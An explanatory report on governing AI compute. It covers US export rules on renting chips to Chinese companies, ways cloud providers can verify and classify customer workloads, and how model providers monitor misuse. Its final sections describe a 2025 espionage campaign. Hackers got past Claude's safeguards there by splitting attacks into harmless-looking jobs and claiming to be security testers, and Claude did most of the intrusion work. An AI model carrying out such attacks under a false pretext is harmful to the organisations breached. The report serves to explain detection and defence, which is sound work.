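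Sending users' data to Japan could slow the service or breach Chinese data law, and the company's own chips would have to suit the training job. But these obstacles come from the company's circumstances, and none of the conditions that WilmerHale, Katten and Holland & Knight describe would limit the number of chips or require the company to account for those it owns.

The exception may not work as written. Katten notes that elsewhere, in the preamble to the rule, BIS gives data centres that run such systems for restricted companies only 90 days before they must have a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

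### Was some of this already illegal?

BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It now reads "for an entity" in the 2023 rule to include chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, even if another company owns the data centre. This reading covers cases where the restricted company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the data centre's only or main remote user, with more than half of its total computing power.

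Read this way, the older control depends on the customer's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power, so the two can give different results. The table covers the case where the data centre has only H100s, the exporter knew about the Chinese tenant when it shipped them, and no exception applies.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to a Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Licence under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it | Licence under section 744.24 |
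|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63.3 million | No | Yes |

BIS says the older control "has never been limited only to" shipments to the restricted companies themselves. It advises companies that violated the control to report themselves, though Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first.

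National Law Review criticises the new reading as retroactive. Companies had apparently understood that Chinese customers could rent chips abroad, and had built data centres for that purpose. BIS argues in its defence that "for" a company can naturally mean more than "to" a company. If a Chinese firm arranged for a data centre to buy chips and then rented nearly all of them, it would be odd to say that the chips were not for that firm. But a 50 per cent limit is hard to derive from the word "for", and a company reading the 2023 text could not have known that this was the limit.

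BIS's own guidance also made the narrower reading reasonable. In May 2025, BIS described training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, but it did not say that large rentals already needed licences on other grounds. The guidance is consistent with such a requirement, since a small rental could raise the same concern about weapons, but a data centre could easily have taken it to mean that ordinary commercial rentals were legal.

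### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale questions whether the rule's legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives BIS power over everything the rule covers. BIS has ordinarily regulated the movement of items, and in 2009 it issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote use through cloud services. The bill would seem less necessary if BIS already had those powers.

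The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

The objection is weakest for new sales of chips. A seller that sends 2,000 H100s to Poland is exporting goods, and export law often makes a licence depend on what the buyer will do with them. BIS can argue that renting out the chips in a data centre to a Chinese company is another end use.

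The objection to BIS's authority is stronger when a foreign operator already owns its chips and only signs a new customer. The operator has sent no chip, software or technology to anyone, which is why BIS considered computing services exempt in 2009. However, the regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, which supports BIS's approach. If a court accepted the objection, BIS could still control new shipments but would lose much of its power over chips already abroad.

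BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centres, as National Law Review points out. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Virginia is none of these. An American cloud company may therefore need a licence to rent 1,000 of its H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese customer, but this section would not require one if the chips were in Virginia.

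A customer training a model may not care whether the chips are in the United States or abroad. The gap is less serious if the aim is to keep chips within reach of American investigators, who can demand records more easily from a company in Virginia than from one in Kuala Lumpur. But it is harder to reconcile with the aim of denying computing power to companies that might work for a foreign army. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have required American providers to identify these customers, but not to refuse them.

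The president has also commented on restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but it is unclear what policy might follow. Such restrictions could move more computing to the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply.

### The burden on operators

An operator needs information that its ordinary bills don't contain. It must group customers by their ultimate parent, count the chips each group can use across linked sites, and find out whether any customer is training or supplying models for someone else. Many existing contracts give the operator no right to that last piece of information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators will have to renegotiate with their customers, who may then have to renegotiate with their own customers.

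Katten advises operators to write contracts that forbid restricted use and resale, and that let the operator audit the customer and suspend or terminate the service. It also suggests that banks financing data centres check compliance with the export rules before lending and treat a violation as a possible default. The banks would then have a financial reason to ask about a data centre's customers, which ordinary compute providers often lack.

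Operators with existing Chinese customers have the least time. A data centre that already provides a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to continue doing so. If it continues without one, it may face restrictions on future exports. Applying by the deadline is not enough, so whether an operator has a licence in time also depends on how fast BIS processes applications. BIS did not define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12 million TPP threshold. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

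The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule has applied since 19 November. The licensing deadline is only 29 days after the comment period ends, which leaves little time for an operator that waits for BIS to clarify the terms.

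## Recognising workloads and checking what customers declare

The US exception for recommender systems depends on what a customer's chips are computing, which a rental bill does not record. Providers can work out the maximum size of the computation from the bill, and they can often use the power, memory and network readings they already collect to tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. To learn anything more specific, they usually have to ask the customer and find a way to check the answer.

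### What a bill can establish

A provider can estimate the size of a computation from its billing records:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100 per cent in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 289 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million.

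The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same 10,000 chips would reach it in 29 days. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that governments rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them. A provider's billing records are a natural place to start checking because customers can hardly falsify them.

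Bills are most useful for ruling out training runs above a given size. Even at full speed, 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 28 million chip-hours, so a customer that has rented only 20 million cannot have done that much training on those chips alone. The weather firm in the earlier example, with 2,000 chips for 90 days, rents 4.3 million chip-hours. At full speed it could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold, but at 40 per cent utilisation it would perform only about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The bill does not show utilisation, so it is not enough to determine whether the firm crosses the threshold.

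Small errors in estimating utilisation matter for large runs. If a provider assumes 35 per cent and the chips reach 40, a customer with 69 million chip-hours performs 1.25 × 10²⁵ more operations than the provider thinks, enough to train a second model above the EU threshold. The peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough, so they probably assumed a slower chip or left a margin.

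Providers can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Chips contain counters that track how many instructions they execute and how much data they move, and power consumption gives a rougher indication. Even a perfect count only sets an upper limit on the size of any one model.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing, which could expose a developer that splits a run between providers. They argue that splitting a run is difficult if the threshold is just above the largest existing models. If the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, and few can supply large enough clusters. This argument is weaker for a developer who wants a model only slightly above the threshold, since two providers might be enough.

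### Comparing the declaration with the machines

Heim and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out how a customer has used its chip-hours. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model within a reasonable time and budget. Most providers specialise, so the list may be short, and the provider can ignore customers who rent anything smaller.

The provider then runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the readings. Providers with similar hardware could pool these labelled records. The provider uses the records to tell kinds of job apart, either by setting thresholds by hand or by training a classifier. A handmade rule might classify a job as large-scale training if it uses tens of thousands of chips, has steady utilisation and sends little traffic to the internet.

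When a customer wants one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what they plan to run. It then classifies the customer's jobs automatically, compares the results with the declaration, and investigates if they conflict or if the classifier is unsure. Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for riskier work.

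Suppose the weather firm declares that it will train a model for 60 days and then produce forecasts with it for 30. On day 20, the classifier labels the workload as inference. The firm may have finished early or be testing a partly trained model, or it may have sublet its chips to a chatbot company. The provider can ask for an explanation and supporting records. If the firm did sublet the chips, its declaration was false, and the provider can act on that even if it never learns what the chatbot was for.

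In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often use such readings to understand customers' workloads. Using the readings to check what customers had declared would be new.

### How training differs from other work

Training a large model is a repeating cycle in which each chip processes part of a batch of data, then the chips exchange their results and update the model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power consumption rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second. Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up, and a meter on the whole building's electricity supply can detect them.

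Inference uses power less regularly than training. A chip processes each prompt in a short burst that uses a lot of power, then generates the answer piece by piece using less. Users send prompts at different times, so the bursts do not line up. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left a margin of only about 3 per cent below the hardware's maximum power rating, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent.

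Training also takes more memory. To run a model, chips must hold its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and some working data for the current requests. To train it, they must also hold a correction for each parameter and usually a running average of earlier corrections. Network traffic is another clue. A training cluster sends a lot of data between its own machines in repeating patterns but little outside the cluster, whereas a chatbot constantly exchanges text with its users.

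Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that energy is the hardest of these signals to hide. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and the customer cannot train without doing the extra work. But a provider that does not know how much text the chips processed cannot measure this ratio directly, so high energy use could mean either training or inference for three times as many users.

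Other kinds of computing can resemble training. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Kimpson and colleagues' method detects a repeating schedule, so any job with a similar cycle can set off a false alarm. Conventional weather simulation might do so, since the chips running it also alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Some AI jobs also combine inference and training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers (inference), and the developer's software then adjusts the model according to how good they were (training).

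### How accurate the classifiers are

The best-known accuracy figure in this field measures how well classifiers tell AI training jobs apart, though people often take it to measure how well they distinguish training from other computing. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled records of 3,430 AI training jobs from a university computing cluster and challenged researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job used. Its own best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time, and *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss and colleagues, 2022) later exceeded 95 per cent. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the classifiers had no examples of inference or other computing to reject.

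The experiment still helps show when to take readings. The same classifier scored 93 per cent on readings from the middle of a job but only 82 per cent on readings from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

Three papers from 2026 address the distinction that matters more for enforcement. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in sensor readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They tested 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power consumption of a whole data centre.

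| Study | Evidence | What the classifier distinguished | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Seven chip readings over 60 seconds; 3,430 training jobs | 26 neural networks | Up to 93% correct |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second; 1,404 runs | Training from everything else | 98.2% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables; 930 five-second recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% correct |
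| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre; five-minute periods | Training from declared inference | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

These are good results, but a provider would still have to deal with many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Suppose a provider had 1,000 large jobs declared as something other than training, and 20 of them were training. At those rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 jobs that were not training, so most of the flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if the provider has to report suspected violations to a regulator.

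Repeated readings help only if the errors are independent. A meter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for every five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day, which a provider could ignore if they were isolated. But a truthfully declared job that merely resembles training would keep setting off the alarm.

The experiments were also easier than commercial use in other ways. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software was probably more uniform than in a commercial data centre. Customers there also use many more combinations of chips and connections. Rahman and Tajdari addressed part of this by training the classifier on eight chip models and testing it on the ninth, and it was still more than 99 per cent accurate. But classifiers trained on a single consumer graphics card often had error rates above 50 per cent on data-centre chips. Providers would also have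 to update their classifiers as developers changed how they train models.

Kimpson and colleagues' method is also of limited use to cloud companies. Their simulation gave one job 90 per cent of the data centre's peak computing power, which fits a building with one developer. In a building with hundreds of customers, a provider would do better to measure each customer's machines separately.

### Customers who disguise their work

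Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who try to evade them. All three 2026 experiments have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining their classifier after each round. It then recognised every disguise it had been trained on. Against unfamiliar disguises it was right 95 per cent of the time on average, or 92 per cent when these included some designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. Accuracy on the hardest group was only 43 to 87 per cent.

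Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on four ways of disguising training, each time after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might not do as well against a new one. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the strongest of eight disguises hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with one false alarm per thousand runs.

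Disguising a workload also requires extra compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so the customer would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training. If the smallest penalty applied to a run of 69 million chip-hours, the customer's bill would show an extra 27 million chip-hours, worth about $54 million. Kimpson and colleagues' strongest disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

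Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitor has the advantage, especially for jobs that use many chips, where they detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training. That seems plausible for the largest runs but less convincing for small ones, since a customer who wants to fine-tune a model for $500 might pay $1,600 to avoid attention. The researchers also invented the disguises themselves, and a customer with millions of dollars at stake might find better ones.

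All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider normally controls the software that manages its machines, so it can collect the readings itself. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, and the provider may have to rely on power and network measurements. A regulator that wants to check a company with its own data centre has a harder task, because the company could send it false readings. This is why Gargiulo and Kulp, and also Kimpson and colleagues, studied meters that an outsider could install. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores using the time and memory that certain calculations take to estimate how busy a chip is when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

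### Repeating part of a training run

Classifiers can test whether a customer is training a model, but not what data it is using. To prove what data it used, the customer can keep a record of the training that someone else can partly reproduce. Suppose the weather firm declares that it trained its model only on public weather records. Every 13 minutes, its software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and the state of the training software. This divides the 90 days of training into about 10,000 segments. The firm also gives an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

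The auditor then picks some segments at random. For each one, the firm hands over the checkpoints at the start and end, the training code and the data it used in between. The auditor confirms that the checkpoints match their hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second. The two rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

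If a fraction p of the segments break the rule, the probability that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments break the rule, checking 299 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. That is about 3 per cent of the weather firm's 10,000 segments. Repeating those 299 would take about 129,000 chip-hours and cost about $258,000, compared with $8.6 million for the whole run.

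The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how rare the violations are, and hardly at all on the length of the run. If 5 per cent of segments break the rule, 59 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1 per cent do, the auditor needs 2,995 checks for the same chance. If a single segment out of 10,000 breaks the rule, 299 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well only against customers that need a large amount of forbidden training.

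The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, it needs 373 checks instead of 299. The auditor must also choose the segments after the firm has handed over the hashes, or the firm could prepare honest records for just those segments.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a version of this approach in which the customer combines its hashes into a tree. The auditor can then confirm that a batch of data belongs to the record without seeing the rest, so the customer can keep most of its data private. In *OVIG* (2026), a company trains a model for someone else and publishes a single hash that covers all its saved checkpoints. A committee then repeats the training for a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints.

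A customer might still be able to forge a record that passes these checks. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) noted that no such method yet had a formal security guarantee. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made forgery harder in two ways. The customer commits in advance to the random numbers its training will use, so it cannot choose them later to fit a forged record. The auditor also tests whether the model does unusually well on data it has just seen, as models temporarily do. If the weather firm's checkpoint does no better on the data it supposedly just learned from than on similar data, the auditor has reason to doubt the firm's record.

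In their experiments, these methods caught every attack then known from earlier research, but this is little evidence that they would catch attacks nobody had thought of. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests further tests, such as checking whether the model improved over time at the rate usual for larger training runs. That test works for training but has no equivalent for inference, where the model does not change.

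Repeating the training can confirm how the firm made the model it presented, but it can't rule out that the firm trained others. The auditor therefore also needs the bill, which shows how many chip-hours the firm used in total. If the bill shows 4.3 million chip-hours and the training record accounts for only 3 million, the firm has to explain the other 1.3 million. The comparison is imprecise because utilisation is uncertain, so a firm could blame a small discrepancy on slow chips.

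*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to look for undeclared models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters they were working on, and an inspector would examine a random sample of chips. Shavit proves that a developer cannot reduce the chance of detection by spreading the same training over more chips for less time each.

This is because the expected number of snapshots depends on total chip-hours. Suppose each of 10,000 chips saves a snapshot at random about once every 100 hours. If a developer runs the forbidden model on 100 chips for 100 hours each, about 63 of them will contain at least one snapshot of it. If the developer spreads the same work over 1,000 chips for ten hours each, about 95 will. An inspector who examined 300 of the 10,000 chips would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding a snapshot in the first case and 94 per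 cent in the second, so spreading out the work makes detection more likely.

Checkpoints are commercially valuable, so a developer may refuse to show them to a cloud company that also sells AI models. An outside auditor could examine the records in confidence and report only a conclusion, as accountants do when they certify how borrowers spent their loans. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that the law could enforce this secrecy. But the auditor would need access to enough suitable chips, and the customer would have to keep its checkpoints until the audit. If each checkpoint took up 100 gigabytes, the weather firm would have to store a petabyte.

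### Attestation and confidential computing

Providers can also use hardware to check a customer's declaration. In attestation, a chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the weather firm agreed to run only a particular version of a training program, the provider could compare the signed hash with the hash of that version.

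A matching hash shows which program the chip loaded, but someone still has to inspect the program to know what it does. A general-purpose training program would produce the same hash whether the firm fed it weather maps or satellite photographs of military bases. To prove anything about the data, the firm would have to run software that also records a hash of the data or measures some property of it.

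Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area of the hardware. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from Intel and AMD support it, and cloud companies increasingly offer it. It suits customers such as hospitals, which may not want a provider's employees to be able to read patient records. Heim and colleagues also see it as a way to reassure foreign customers, since a government cannot force a provider to hand over data that the provider cannot read.

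The same protection prevents the provider from examining a suspicious program in the machine's memory, even if the contract allows it. The provider can still count chip-hours and measure power and the volume of network traffic, so it can classify the workload. But it may lose access to some of the chip's own counters, because detailed readings can reveal confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings privacy-preserving because none contains a customer's code or data. However, Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals, sometimes at much finer resolution, to reconstruct a model's structure and even its parameters.

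Confidential computing could improve enforcement if the customer agreed to reveal selected facts. A program in the protected area could measure the size of the training run or test the finished model, and the chip could sign the result without revealing anything else. The provider would know less about the job overall but have better evidence about what the restriction covers. A customer with something to hide has no reason to volunteer these facts, so the provider or the law would have to require them.

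### What exists and what is still a proposal

Bills and hardware readings are in everyday use. Ansari, who rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, considers billing records ready to use and classification ready where customers cooperate. He is more cautious about customers who resist, though the later experiments have partly answered his concern. These were research experiments, and none shows a cloud company using a classifier to enforce a contract. Reuel and colleagues list proving how a developer trained a model as another unsolved problem, and describe many of the tools in their survey as "hypothetical and speculative".

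Confidential computing is also a commercial product, but Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated its use for proving facts about AI workloads in production. Secure meters inside chips are further away. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Shavit's scheme would also need chips with special software that saves the snapshots.

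Signed training records are closer to practical use, at least for small jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of a training platform. Developers submit a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training and produces a signed record of what it did. The record is convincing because the platform did the work, in an arrangement that resembles managed training. So far, the prototype handles only prediction and classification tasks with tables and images.

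*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements for large language models. Each statement would cover the data, the code, the type of chip and the start and end times, and include a hash of the finished model so that nobody could attach the statement to a different model. But if the developer signs its own statement, the signature only proves who made it and that nobody has changed it since, so the developer could still have lied.

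### From the computation to its purpose

These methods are most useful for restrictions on the size or type of a computation. Billing records are enough to show that a customer stayed well below 10²⁶ operations, and checking the export threshold takes even less information because it counts only the speed of the chips. A classifier could help enforce a ban on cryptocurrency mining. It might also help with the exception for recommender systems, since Tang and colleagues could tell many kinds of neural network apart. But their examples did not include recommender systems, and all the customers had been honest about what they were running.

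When a restriction concerns purpose, the best clue is often the training data. The methods of Choi and colleagues could show whether a developer had used a particular collection of viral genetic sequences, for example. A regulator would then know which models deserve attention, but not what the developer intended to do with them. For inference, the best clues are in the prompts, which a provider of rented chips normally cannot read.

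These methods also cannot detect substitution, because they examine only the chips that someone has agreed to monitor. The video company in the earlier example could pass every test in Japan, whatever it did with its own chips in China.

Even full monitoring of the chips may not show whether a workload is permitted, because that can depend on facts outside the computer. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on recordings of its customers' voices to recognise callers, and a criminal fine-tunes the same model on stolen recordings to impersonate them. The power readings could be identical, and both could produce accurate training records. To tell them apart, the provider would have to find out where the recordings came from and what each customer did with the finished model.

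## Monitoring requests to hosted models

Unlike a company that rents out chips, the provider of a hosted model can read its customers' requests. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic monitor these requests for forbidden uses and have published dozens of cases they found. But they have to find a few abusers among millions of customers, and a customer can split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary.

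### From request to sanction

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write an email telling a bank's customers to confirm their passwords on a new website. The provider can first run the prompt through a classifier that scores it for forbidden content, and block the prompt if the score is too high. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. Another classifier can check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway.

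These checks mostly judge one exchange at a time. The customer could try again and ask for a friendly reminder to sign in on the bank's new site, which a real bank might also request. The provider therefore adds up the warning signs across each account's exchanges.

Adding up a customer's flags works better than acting on a single one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 and catches nine in ten requests for phishing emails. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month will get about one flag, while a fraudster who sends 100 requests for phishing emails will get about 90. A threshold of ten flags would easily separate the two if false flags were random, but in practice they tend to fall on the same people, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day.

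An abuser can stay below any such threshold by using many accounts, so investigators also look for links between accounts. They compare IP addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and other metadata, such as the software that sent each request. These links can mislead, because unrelated people may use the same internet connection or reseller. They can also lead to accounts that have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a freelance team in Russia that used Claude to write software for attack drones. Investigators connected nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

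Human reviewers usually examine the most serious cases before the provider decides how to respond. At Anthropic, a threat intelligence team does this. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn users, limit or slow their access, and suspend or terminate their accounts when it suspects a violation. Anthropic can also require identity verification if an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve.

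### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

No company has enough staff to read millions of conversations, and many customers would object if it tried. Anthropic built a system called Clio to show its staff what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024).

In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Software then groups conversations with similar summaries. The model gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad topic such as software development and move down to narrower ones. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that might still identify someone.

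Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. The test shows that Clio can describe what customers do as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can find rare abuse. Clio could miss a topic that accounts for one conversation in 100,000 without affecting its score. To protect privacy, it also leaves out groups below a minimum size, which hides a lone abuser.

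Clio is more useful against abuse that involves many accounts. For safety work, Anthropic runs it in a form that lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam to influence search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts all used prompts with a similar structure.

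### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in workload classification, because abusers make up such a small share of accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 abusers and 9,999 innocent customers, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to abusers.

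In general, the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of accounts that belong to abusers, s is the share of abusers the detector catches, and f is the share of other accounts it wrongly flags. In this example p is only 0.0001, so even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than there are abusers to catch.

A provider that banned every flagged account would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each abuser. Having people check the flags instead would take about 1,800 hours, at ten minutes per flag.

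A second signal can reduce the false alarms. Suppose the provider also checks whether each flagged account shares a payment card or login address with an account it has already banned, and that this is true of 80 per cent of abusers and 1 per cent of other customers. If the provider acts only when both signals appear, and their errors are independent, it flags 720 abusers and about 100 innocent customers. Nearly 88 per cent of the flags are now correct, and reviewing them takes about 137 hours. However, 280 abusers escape instead of 100.

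The improvement depends on the two signals being independent. A second classifier that reads the same prompts would probably flag the same toxicologist. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the innocent customers flagged by the first signal are also flagged by the second.

| Rule for flagging an account | Abusers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
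|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Both signals, with unrelated mistakes | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Both signals, with many of the same mistakes | 720 | 5,000 | 13% |

Providers therefore have good reason to combine what a customer writes with other evidence, such as how the customer pays and connects. Anthropic's two best-documented cases both relied on evidence beyond the content of individual prompts.

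### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

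The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The software assigned these jobs to several copies of Claude, collected the results and selected the next step. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences.

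Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take. They had to check Claude's work because its findings sometimes included passwords that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public.

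The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to begin. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but did not disclose the exact signal. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could have done by hand.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing a system to detect automated attacks earlier.

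The case is good evidence that monitoring behaviour over time can reveal a purpose that is not apparent from single requests. It also shows that harm can occur before a pattern emerges, because some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access to victims' systems on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts could not undo that. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it might have missed the group's work with other tools.

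### The accounts that copied Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to distil Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

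According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. These services spread their requests over large networks of accounts, some with Anthropic and some with other companies' clouds. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to notice.

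The three companies exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude, an average of about 690 per account, which a busy programmer might reach alone. The prompts could also look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a user telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The pattern became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

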